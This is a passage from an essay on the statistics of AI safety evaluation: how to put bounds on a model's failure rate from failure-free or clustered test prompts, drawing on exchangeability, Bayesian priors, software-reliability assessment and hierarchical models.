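The theorem assumes an endless series of prompts, which no real series is, and its conclusion can fail for short series. Suppose an evaluator knows that exactly one of two prompts causes a failure but not which one. The two orders are equally likely, so the prompts are exchangeable. No average over values of θ can reproduce this opinion, because every value of θ leaves some chance that both prompts have the same outcome, which the evaluator has ruled out. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that the conclusion holds approximately when the tested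 prompts are a small part of a long exchangeable series. If an evaluator tests k prompts from a series of n, some average over θ gives every possible event a probability within 4k/n of the evaluator's own. For 1,000 prompts from a series of a million, the difference is at most 0.4 percentage points.

An exact version also exists for a finite list. An evaluator who regards all N prompts on the list as exchangeable has the same opinions as someone drawing balls without replacement from an urn of N balls, an unknown number of which represent failures. A design-based evaluator can use the same mathematics when a computer draws prompts at random from a log. The subjective evaluator's justification is instead that they see no relevant difference between the prompts they ran and the ones they didn't.

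### No failures in 1,000 prompts

Suppose a model does not fail on any of 1,000 prompts. The evaluator regards these and any future prompts as exchangeable, and started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n prompts without a failure, the weight on each rate θ is proportional to (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability that the rate exceeds t is the share of this weight above t, which is (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting (1 − t)¹⁰⁰¹ equal to 0.05 gives t = 0.299%, so the evaluator can say that the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% probability.

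The one-sided confidence limit is almost identical. The earlier formula for a fixed set with no failures becomes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which again gives p = 0.299%. Both calculations give a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided the report covers more than 30 patients.

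The agreement depends on the prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner match the rule. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and its limit for 1,000 safe answers is about 0.19%. So an evaluator who claims to have no opinion must still choose between limits that differ by more than a third.

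In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) take this conflict as a reason to use a prior that contains what the evaluator knows. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions, and conclude that "It is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a developer is choosing between the model above and an older one whose failure rate is known to be 0.2%. If the developer judges the new model by its upper limit of 0.3%, the old model looks safer. But under the uniform prior, there is an 86% probability that the new model's rate is below 0.2%.

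De Finetti and Savage preferred to avoid unknown rates altogether and state probabilities for things people can observe. The same opinions imply that the model has a 1,001/2,001 chance, or about 50%, of getting through another 1,000 prompts without a failure, and about a 6% chance of failing more than three times. Tuyl and colleagues therefore object to a common extension of the rule that treats three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in future trials, since the 95% limit in this case is four.

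### A small doubt about relevance

So far the evaluator has assumed that the test prompts and users' prompts are exchangeable. Suppose instead that the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to the test results being uninformative about deployment. Users might phrase requests so differently from the test's writers that success on one kind of prompt is no guide to success on the other. If the results are uninformative, the evaluator still has the uniform prior for the failure rate in deployment.

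The probability that the deployment rate exceeds t is now an average over the two possibilities, and the 95% limit is the solution of

0.9(1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.05.

With 1,000 prompts, the first term is practically zero unless t is very small, so the limit is close to the solution of 0.1(1 − t) = 0.05, which is 50%. Without the 10% doubt, the limit would be 0.3%.

More prompts of the same kind would not help. Before the test, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%. The first ten safe answers lower it to 50.4%, and the other 990 lower it only to 50%. A million more would leave it there. Safe answers can't reduce the evaluator's doubt about whether the test is relevant, because the evaluator expected the same results either way.

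The 95% limit rises sharply once the evaluator's doubt exceeds 5%. It is 0.45% with a doubt of 4%, 17% with a doubt of 6%, and 75% with a doubt of 20%. The limit leaves out the worst 5% of possibilities, so it can fail to reflect a doubt smaller than that. The average failure rate, which is the probability that the model fails on the next prompt in deployment, is a better guide here. With a doubt of 4%, it is 2.1%, compared with 0.1% for an evaluator who has no doubt. A developer who saw only the 0.45% limit would therefore underestimate the expected number of failures by a factor of more than four.

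Few evaluators would believe that a model already trained for safety is as likely to fail on 90% of requests as on 1%. The table shows the 95% limit for three evaluators who all see a 10% chance that the test is irrelevant but disagree about what failure rate to expect in deployment if it is. Each evaluator uses a single prior for both the test prompts and deployment.

| Prior for the failure rate | After 1,000 safe answers | After 100,000 safe answers |
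|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with an average of 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of 5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Average of 1% | 0.71% | 0.70% |

The evaluator whose prior has an average of 5% holds the same opinions as someone who started with a uniform prior and then saw 18 relevant prompts without a failure. For an average of 1%, the equivalent is 98 prompts. With a 10% doubt, the limit is always near the median of the prior, so after a long test the limit mainly reflects what the evaluator thought beforehand.

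Testing helps more if the evaluator's doubt is milder. Suppose the evaluator is sure that the test is informative but thinks there is a 10% chance that users' prompts fail ten times as often as the test prompts. With a uniform prior on the test prompts' failure rate, the limit is about 0.7% after 1,000 safe answers and about 0.007% after 100,000. Because the evaluator has a definite view about how the two rates might differ, the test results are also evidence about the failure rate on users' prompts.

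A few prompts from deployment can lower the limit more than any number of extra test prompts. Suppose the evaluator with the uniform prior draws 20 requests at random from early deployment traffic and the model answers all of them safely. The chance of this was 98% if the test is relevant and about 5% if it is irrelevant. The result therefore reduces the evaluator's doubt about the test's relevance from 10% to about 0.5%, and the limit returns to 0.3%. The limit falls this much because the uniform prior allowed for very high failure rates, which 20 safe answers make very unlikely. For the evaluator who expected an average failure rate of 1%, the same 20 answers reduce the limit only from 0.71% to about 0.5%.

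### Exchangeable with which prompts?

An evaluator could be certain that the tested prompts are exchangeable with one another and still doubt that they are exchangeable with users' prompts. An interval for the failure rate in deployment is justified only if the evaluator judges the tested prompts to be exchangeable with users' prompts too.

Suppose a program writes test requests by filling in a template with a randomly chosen topic and excuse. Before seeing these requests, an evaluator has no reason to expect one to fail more often than another, so their outcomes are exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem then implies an unknown failure rate for the program's requests, and another for users' requests if those are exchangeable among themselves, but it does not imply that the two rates are equal. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) treats the weaker belief that outcomes are exchangeable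 within groups but not between them as a separate case, with its own result for inference about a population. The evaluator needs further beliefs about how the two rates are related, and the 10% doubt is one way to express them.

If failures cluster in one author's prompts, the evaluator can see that the tested prompts are not exchangeable with one another. Prompts that share an author or a scenario call for a hierarchical model, which treats them as exchangeable only within their group. But the results cover only the tested prompts, so they can't test the judgement that users' prompts are exchangeable with those, just as they can't test a superpopulation model's claims about prompts outside the set.

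An example in Freedman (1995), *Issues in the Foundations of Statistics*, shows how easily people pass from one judgement to the other. United Airlines Flight 140 landed on time on 192 of the last 365 days. If someone picks one of those days at random, the chance of an on-time landing is exactly 192/365. But that figure is wrong for a passenger flying on the Friday before Christmas, who knows why that day is not exchangeable with the others. A developer who releases a model the week after a new jailbreak appears on a forum is in a similar position.

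*Exchangeability and Data Analysis* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1993) argues that such judgements of similarity are the basis of statistics. It describes them as "more primitive than those of probability" and says they matter even in analyses with no probabilities, or only contrived ones. On this account, every evaluator who generalises from a test has judged the untested prompts to be similar to the tested ones, even if they report an ordinary confidence interval and have never heard of exchangeability. The subjective view has the advantage of making this judgement explicit. Someone who writes "I regard these 1,000 prompts as exchangeable with next month's harmful requests" will probably notice how much they are claiming.

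### Why should anyone else accept the result?

Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, argue that subjective probability is the right tool for data that nobody sampled. They were writing for political scientists who compare countries. A typical study covers all of the rich democracies, about 15 to 21 depending on the definition, so the researcher did not draw them from a larger group and cannot collect more. Western and Jackman call such data "nonstochastic", a term they took from Freedman and Lane, and say that confidence intervals do not apply.

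Like Berk and Freedman, they reject the superpopulation, here a set of possible histories, as highly speculative. They also argue that dropping statistical inference because the data are complete commits the researcher to believing that history could not have turned out differently. Subjective probability avoids both problems, and it lets researchers use what they know from historical and qualitative work. A safety evaluator could similarly use the failure rates of earlier models or the findings of expert testers.

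This is a good argument that people can have justified uncertainty without random sampling, but it is less helpful for generalising to new prompts. Political scientists who study all the rich democracies want to explain what happened in those countries. A safety evaluator usually wants to know about prompts that are not in the data, so they must also judge that the tested and untested prompts are exchangeable, even if they adopt a different meaning of probability.

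Freedman, who contributed to both the objection to imaginary populations and the descriptive reading of significance levels, was just as critical of the subjective view. He granted that it is internally consistent and that people may form opinions however they please, but asked "why should the results carry any weight for others?" He doubted the argument from betting because most people rarely bet. In his experience, neither decision-makers nor their statisticians have prior probabilities. Statisticians make up mathematically convenient priors, which come to seem natural through use. The uniform prior on a failure rate fits this description, since hardly anyone who tests a new model believes that all failure rates are equally likely.

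People who start with different priors can keep disagreeing however much data they collect. The usual reply is that they come to agree because the data eventually outweigh the prior, but Freedman pointed out that there are also theorems in which the prior outweighs any amount of data, particularly in complicated problems. Doubt about the test's relevance is a simple example. Suppose two evaluators have uniform priors on the failure rate, but one gives a 1% probability to the test being irrelevant to deployment and the other gives 10%. After 100,000 safe answers, the first evaluator's 95% upper limit on the deployment failure rate is about 0.003%, while the second's is still 50%. They agree about the test prompts, but more testing of the same kind won't bring them any closer on deployment.

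Freedman also thought that people expected too much of de Finetti's theorem. The theorem shows how parts of a person's opinion are connected. Someone who regards the outcomes as exchangeable must also expect the share of failures to settle to a limit, but that expectation is part of the opinion and has no effect on the outcomes. A person who dislikes this consequence can revise the opinion, "which will have no impact outside your head". So the theorem lets an evaluator replace an imaginary population with a judgement about prompts, but it is not evidence that the judgement is correct.

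Other statisticians thought the two sides were closer than this. Berger (1997), replying to Freedman, agreed that statistical models deserve more scepticism but questioned whether there is any real alternative to using them. He also defended a school of Bayesians who aim for objectivity. Lehmann, in *Foundational Issues in Statistics*, found that the schools are less sharply divided in practice than the heated debate suggests, and that each borrows tools from the other. Freedman conceded that analysts on his side also rely on judgement and experience.

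An evaluator can partly meet his objection by publishing the limit for several priors and several levels of doubt. Western and Jackman make a similar check in their analysis of trade union membership, a subject two scholars had disputed in print, by testing how far the conclusions depend on prior beliefs. Readers can then use their own opinions instead of the evaluator's. A reader who thinks there is a 4% chance that the test is irrelevant would find a limit of 0.45%, and one who thinks the chance is 10% would find a limit of 50%. But when reasonable opinions lead to limits this far apart, the test has not settled the question, and a single credible interval would hide that.

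### Does a Bayesian need a random draw?

If intervals can rest on an evaluator's opinion, it is unclear why the evaluator should draw prompts at random. The statistician Debabrata Basu argued around 1970 that once the data are collected, how the sample was chosen does not affect what the data show.

He illustrated this with a story about a circus owner who needs to know the total weight of 50 elephants. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw and gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the other elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900. The draw picks Sambo. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is only slightly more than the weight of Sambo alone. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900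 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is correct on average over all possible draws, even though each draw gives an absurd estimate.

Basu's underlying argument does not depend on those probabilities, which a defender of random sampling can fairly say nobody competent would choose. In the earlier example, an evaluator draws two prompts from a list of five, A to E. Before the test, the evaluator has a prior probability for every possible pattern of failures on the list. After running A and B, the evaluator discards the patterns that disagree with the results and multiplies the prior probability of each remaining pattern by the probability of drawing A and B, which is 1/10 for every pattern. This common factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the sampling design does not affect the result. Conclusions about C, D and E then depend only on the two results and the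 evaluator's prior.

Basu's argument works because the chance of picking A and B was the same whatever the pattern of failures. Random sampling guarantees this, but an engineer who picks prompts that look likely to cause trouble is more likely to pick A and B if those are the two that fail. The chance then differs between patterns and no longer cancels out, so the evaluator has to model how the engineer chose, and the conclusions depend on how accurate that model is.

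Donald Rubin developed this point in papers from 1976 and 1978. He called a selection process ignorable if a Bayesian can correctly leave it out of the analysis, and explained that randomisation is valuable to a Bayesian because it makes selection ignorable. A Bayesian who draws prompts at random may never use the selection probabilities in a formula, but doesn't have to guess what the engineer was thinking. The conclusions also depend less on the prior, because the evaluator doesn't need an opinion about how selection and failure are related.

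Basu's and Rubin's mathematics are compatible. Basu was right that a random draw does not require the evaluator to ignore other information. If a draw contains far too many requests about weapons, a sensible evaluator takes that into account, regardless of what would happen on average over other draws. But Rubin's point matters more for hand-picked prompts, because the evaluator seldom knows enough about the selection to say that it is ignorable.

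A random draw also partly answers Freedman's question about why others should care. If a computer shuffles a log and the evaluator runs the first 1,000 conversations, even a reader who distrusts the evaluator has no reason to think that the tested conversations differ from the rest. Readers may have different priors for the failure rate, but they can all accept that the tested and untested conversations are exchangeable, so with 1,000 tested conversations they will usually reach similar conclusions about the log.

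### Failure-free tests of safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have long reasoned from tests without failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much such tests can prove. Civil aircraft often had to meet a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation because it gives a probability for the event of interest rather than a statement about a parameter. They showed that if a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with a particular form of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

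t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, just as a model with 1,000 safe answers has a 50% chance of answering another 1,000 prompts safely. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure has to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Observers who can't wait that long need strong prior beliefs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who requires a 50% chance of a million hours without a failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to have that much confidence in the program before testing starts.

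They begin this calculation by asking the reader to "ignore possible reservations about whether this testing is representative of operational use". Earlier in the paper, they explain that predicting how reliable a program will be in operation requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive. The same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and no one knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. So the 50% is sound when the test inputs occur about as often as they will in use. Most sets of safety prompts don't meet this condition.

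Cheaper computing has since made very long tests possible in some cases. In their 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini observe that once the number of test runs is no longer the obstacle, other doubts limit how much confidence testing can give. One is whether the test oracle, the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. Automatic graders play this role in AI safety tests. Littlewood and Strigini now recommend treating such doubts as probabilities and combining them with the test results, much as with the 10% doubt.

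Engineers who do this face Freedman's problem of where the prior comes from. One response is conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). The assessor states only the beliefs they can support with evidence, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some target. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test and reports that conclusion.

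In an example from *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the assessor of a self-driving car is 90% confident that the probability of a fatal event is at most 1 in 10 billion per mile and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 100 million. In the worst case, the other 10% of the assessor's probability lies just above 1 in 100 million, where failures are hardest to detect. In that case, about 75 million miles without a fatal event are enough, compared with 300 million under the rule of three, so even a modest belief supported by evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed.

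Salako and Muhammad emphasise that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that naive attempts to be cautious can produce overconfidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can also happen when records lack detail. If a log records that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad's model also assumes that the cases come independently from a stable pattern of use, which they describe as approximately true at best.

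Researchers have extended the method to tests done under conditions that differ from those of use, which is the usual situation in AI safety testing. According to Salako and colleagues, past operation counts as evidence under the industrial standard IEC 61508 only for an identical system under identical conditions. They agree that after a change the old results are no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict, but they argue that the results are still relevant and propose a way to measure how relevant. The assessor states a probability that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and the method computes the worst case consistent with that belief.

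The old results have limited benefit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in winter and is about to operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer driving scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to only 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would.

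With enough evidence from the old conditions, the worst-case confidence in the new ones can even fall. In one case that Salako and colleagues analyse, the assessor is 95% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. The worst-case confidence in the new conditions peaks after about 460 million failure-free runs under the old ones, then declines. Such a long record implies that the old conditions are almost perfectly safe. To be no worse, the new conditions would have to be almost perfectly safe too, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the new conditions are bad precisely when the old ones are excellent. Salako and colleagues suggest that assessors who get such a result check whether their stated beliefs reflect their evidence.

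Their analysis of stress testing is particularly relevant to safety prompts, which are often harder than ordinary requests. Suppose requests come in several types, and let qᵢ be the failure rate on type i. If a share aᵢ of the test requests and a share bᵢ of users' requests belong to type i, the failure rates in the test and in use are

Σ aᵢqᵢ and Σ bᵢqᵢ.

If the test contains a larger share of the types that fail more often, and each qᵢ is the same in both settings, the failure rate in use can't exceed the rate in the test. In the earlier example, the model failed on 1% of blunt requests and 15% of disguised ones, and half of the test requests were disguised, so the overall rate was 8%. The rate among users is below 8% as long as fewer than half of their requests are disguised. The evaluator doesn't need to know the exact share, so an upper limit from a deliberately difficult test can apply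 to deployment without a random sample of users' requests.

The argument rests on beliefs that could be wrong. The evaluator may have misjudged which types are difficult, or users may disguise requests better than the test's writers did, in which case 15% is too low for real disguised requests. Salako and colleagues therefore assign a probability to the whole argument, based on how often similar reasoning has failed before. For safety prompts, that probability could come from a record of predictions checked against real traffic, like the one OpenAI has begun to collect.

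## What happens when prompts come in related groups?

An evaluator can get 160 test prompts by thinking of 160 different dangers, or by thinking of 16 and writing ten versions of each. The textbook formula gives both sets the same standard error. But a model that handles one version of a request safely will probably handle the other nine safely too, so the second set provides less information than the first. Prompts also provide less information when they share an author, a topic or a source text, or are translations of one another.

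Both arguments for extending a result to new prompts have to change when the prompts are related. The simple superpopulation argument depends on every prompt being an independent draw. An evaluator with ten versions of each scenario has to imagine drawing scenarios first and then prompts within them. The exchangeability argument needs a similar change, because a failure on one version of a scenario makes failure more likely on the other nine than on prompts from other scenarios.

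### How much a related prompt adds

Suppose a test has n prompts in equal groups of m. Each prompt's score, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). Scores from different groups are independent, but any two scores from the same group have a correlation of ρ, and therefore a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The number of failures in one group has a variance equal to the sum of its m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

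mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The groups are independent, so their variances add up to np(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate, and a square root gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the textbook formula, and the second is how much grouping widens it. If each group has its own failure rate, ρ is the share of p(1 − p) that comes from differences between the groups' rates. Grouping makes no difference when ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, every prompt in a group has the same outcome, so the test gives only as much information as one prompt from each group would.

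Anthropic built its test on influence operations from 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Suppose a model fails in 16 of the 160 conversations, or 10%. The standard error for new scenarios of the same kind then depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Widening factor | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 points | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 points | 84 |
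| 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.6 points | 43 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 points | 22 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.5 points | 16 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, compared with 5% to 15% under the simple formula. Generating 100 conversations per scenario instead of ten would reduce the standard error only from 4.6 to 4.2 points. Spreading the original 160 conversations over 80 scenarios, two per scenario, would reduce it to 2.7 points.

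Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with ten runs each, treating all 10,000 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.12 points. The correlation between runs of the same prompt is about 0.49, so the widening factor is 2.3. Multiplying by it gives the correct superpopulation standard error of 0.28 points.

Grouping has an especially large effect when a model never fails. If 160 independent conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.9%. But if the conversations come from 16 scenarios of ten each, and all ten in a scenario always have the same outcome, the evaluator has only 16 independent results, and the limit is 17%. The evaluator can't tell which limit is closer to the truth, because data without failures can't show whether failures come in groups.

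### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has seen some failures can estimate the widening without working out ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's total. The sum of these squares, divided by n², estimates the variance of that average. Differences in opposite directions cancel within a group, so the result is large only when failures bunch together.

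Suppose all 16 failures in the example come from two scenarios, with eight in each. Those two scenarios have totals of 8 − 1 = 7, and the other 14 have totals of −1. The squared totals add up to 112, so the standard error is √112/160, or 6.6 points, compared with 2.4 from the simple formula.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the simple standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10.

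The MGSM ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Anthropic's harmful requests come in seven languages. If these are translations of the same requests, and the versions of each request have a similar correlation, the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide, or about ±1.2 instead of the ±0.73 from the simple formula. This is only a rough estimate, because safety failures may well be more or less consistent across languages than arithmetic mistakes.

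Bunched failures alone do not justify the correction. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision depends on how the data were selected and what the researcher wants to learn. For a sample, the correction is justified when the population contains groups that the sample missed. An evaluator who wants to know about other influence operations should therefore treat the 16 scenarios as groups. An evaluator who cares only about these 16 has missed none, so the only remaining randomness is in the conversations generated from each. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for the 16 scenarios alone is about 2.0 points, less than the simple formula gives.

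Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 groups, where a treatment helps everyone in half of the groups and harms everyone in the rest. They drew a random sample of individuals 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect about 95% of the time, while the clustered ones were much too wide. Likewise, an evaluator who draws individual conversations at random from a log can use the ordinary formula even if many of them come from one user.

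### When a test has few sources

Evaluators rarely know how often their intervals contain the target. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this by drawing small tests from large pools of questions with known average scores. One pool came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, then drew sets of 100 problems from varying numbers of templates. Each set included 16 answers per problem.

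| How the 100 problems were drawn | Typical chance error in the score | Coverage of the simple 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

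The simple interval was 13 to 14 points wide in every row, even though the actual chance error more than tripled. The templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance between problems, so extra variants of one template added little information. Coverage in the first row is above 95% partly because the computer drew the templates without replacement from a fairly small pool, and the simple formula doesn't include a correction for that. In a separate run, Qiu set some questions aside as a pilot and measured coverage only on the rest. Coverage in that run fell from 99% to 54%.

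The last column shows a cluster bootstrap, the resampling counterpart of clustered standard errors. It resamples whole templates instead of individual problems. It works well with 50 templates but not with 10, because 10 are too few to show how much templates vary.

The problem is worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from four repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 82%. Coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because resampling a single group always returns the same group. The simple interval still had 83% coverage with one repository. Tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, with a typical ρ of about 0.04, so ignoring the groups caused less error than trying to estimate the variation between them from one group.

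The clustered formula can fail in the same way on a safety test with 16 scenarios. If each scenario has exactly one of the 16 failures, the deviations from the overall failure rate add up to zero within every group, so the standard error is also zero. This doesn't justify concluding that new scenarios would also fail exactly 10% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns texts written by the same individuals, proposes adding an invented individual to the data before resampling to safeguard the interval.

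Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the simple interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Templates based on 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, and using it restored coverage to between 93% and 98% when the problems came from 50, 20 or 10 templates. On SWE-bench, Qiu estimated ρ from earlier systems' results, and the widened interval had 94% to 95% coverage even with one repository. A developer who has tested several models on the same scenarios could estimate ρ in a similar way, but the correlation differs between models. Across 129 SWE-bench submissions, most values fell between 0.007 and 0.073.

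The remedy worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. In safety testing, the equivalent is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a harmful request succeeds, which matters because a determined user can keep trying.

### Dependence without visible groups

Prompts can depend on one another even when no label, such as a shared template or repository, records the connection. Berk and Freedman use a simulation of probation officers to show how much this can matter. An officer who has just cited someone for breaking the rules becomes stricter and has a 50% chance of citing the next person. After a case without a citation, the chance is 10%. If an investigator sees 17 citations in 100 cases, the textbook standard error is 0.038, but the correct one is 0.058.

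An investigator who looks for dependence would probably find it in that example, since the correlation between consecutive cases is about 0.40. In a second version, the officer treats each new person like the most similar of the last four cases, which the simulation picks at random. The correlation between consecutive cases falls to about 0.12, which is hard to detect in 100 cases. But the correct standard error rises slightly, to 0.062, because the dependence now extends over more cases.

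Someone writing jailbreak prompts may work like the second officer, reusing a trick that succeeded a few prompts ago in a new setting and dropping one that failed. The resulting prompts don't fall into separate groups, so the evaluator has nothing to cluster by. Berk and Freedman note that dependence can also make the simple interval too wide, if each outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely next time. They expect it to be more common for an outcome to make the same outcome more likely, because in social life "proximity seems to breed similarity".

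### Partial exchangeability and hierarchical models

An evaluator who relies on personal probabilities can describe groups through partial exchangeability, another of de Finetti's ideas. The evaluator judges that swapping two conversations within a scenario, or swapping two whole scenarios, doesn't change the probabilities, but that moving a single conversation to another scenario may change them.

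If both series could continue indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem applies at each level. Within a scenario, the judgement implies an unknown failure rate. Across scenarios, it implies that these rates behave like independent draws from an unknown common distribution. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. A simple version for scenario j, with failure rate θⱼ and sⱼ failures in m conversations, is

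θⱼ ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

sⱼ ~ Binomial(m, θⱼ).

The symbol "~" means "has the distribution". The Beta distribution describes rates between 0 and 1. Its average here is μ, the failure rate over all scenarios of this kind, and κ controls how similar the scenarios' failure rates are. The evaluator also needs priors for μ and κ. This model implies a correlation of ρ = 1/(κ + 1) between conversations in the same scenario, so it widens the interval just as the earlier formula does.

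The model also estimates each scenario's failure rate by combining the scenario's own results with the overall rate, a method called shrinkage or partial pooling. If the overall rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3, then κ is about 2.3, and the overall rate counts as much as 2.3 extra conversations. A scenario with six failures in ten gets an estimate of about 50% instead of 60%, and one with no failures in ten gets about 2% instead of zero. *Hierarchical Models*, a set of course notes, describes pooling as usually more efficient than analysing each group separately.

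Bowyer and colleagues tested a model of this form on small simulated evaluations. Neither the simple interval nor Miller's clustered one had the right coverage, but the hierarchical credible interval came close. In their main simulation, though, they generated the data from the same kind of hierarchical model. A real set of scenarios might contain 14 that never cause failures and two that nearly always do, a pattern that no smooth distribution describes well.

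Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their statistical model gives each domain its own success rate, converts the rates to log-odds, and treats the log-odds as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown average and spread. A larger version places subdomains within domains and domains within AI models.

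Luettgau and colleagues estimated a success rate of 47% for coding, with a 95% credible interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. They argue that conventional error bars are much narrower and encourage overconfidence, but their charts compare conventional bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. Conventional 95% intervals for these two domains are almost the same as theirs. Their statistical model treats questions within a domain as independent, so it doesn't widen the interval when several RACE-H questions are about the same passage.

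The hierarchical model makes a bigger difference to the overall score. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because more than five times as many questions came from reasoning as from coding. The hierarchical model puts the overall rate midway between the two domains, with an interval that covers both of theirs. An interval this wide is sensible, because results in two domains are weak evidence about performance in a third. Two domains are also too few to establish how much domains vary in general, so the width depends heavily on the prior. The prior in the published model gives a 95% probability that the spread between domains is below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 apart.

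Luettgau and colleagues also analysed GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A single shared success rate would describe such data badly, so they gave each task its own rate, as in the Beta model above.

A later paper from the same project, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and two methods that ignore groups. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that depends heavily on its prior also changes little when data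 are added or removed.

### Choosing the groups

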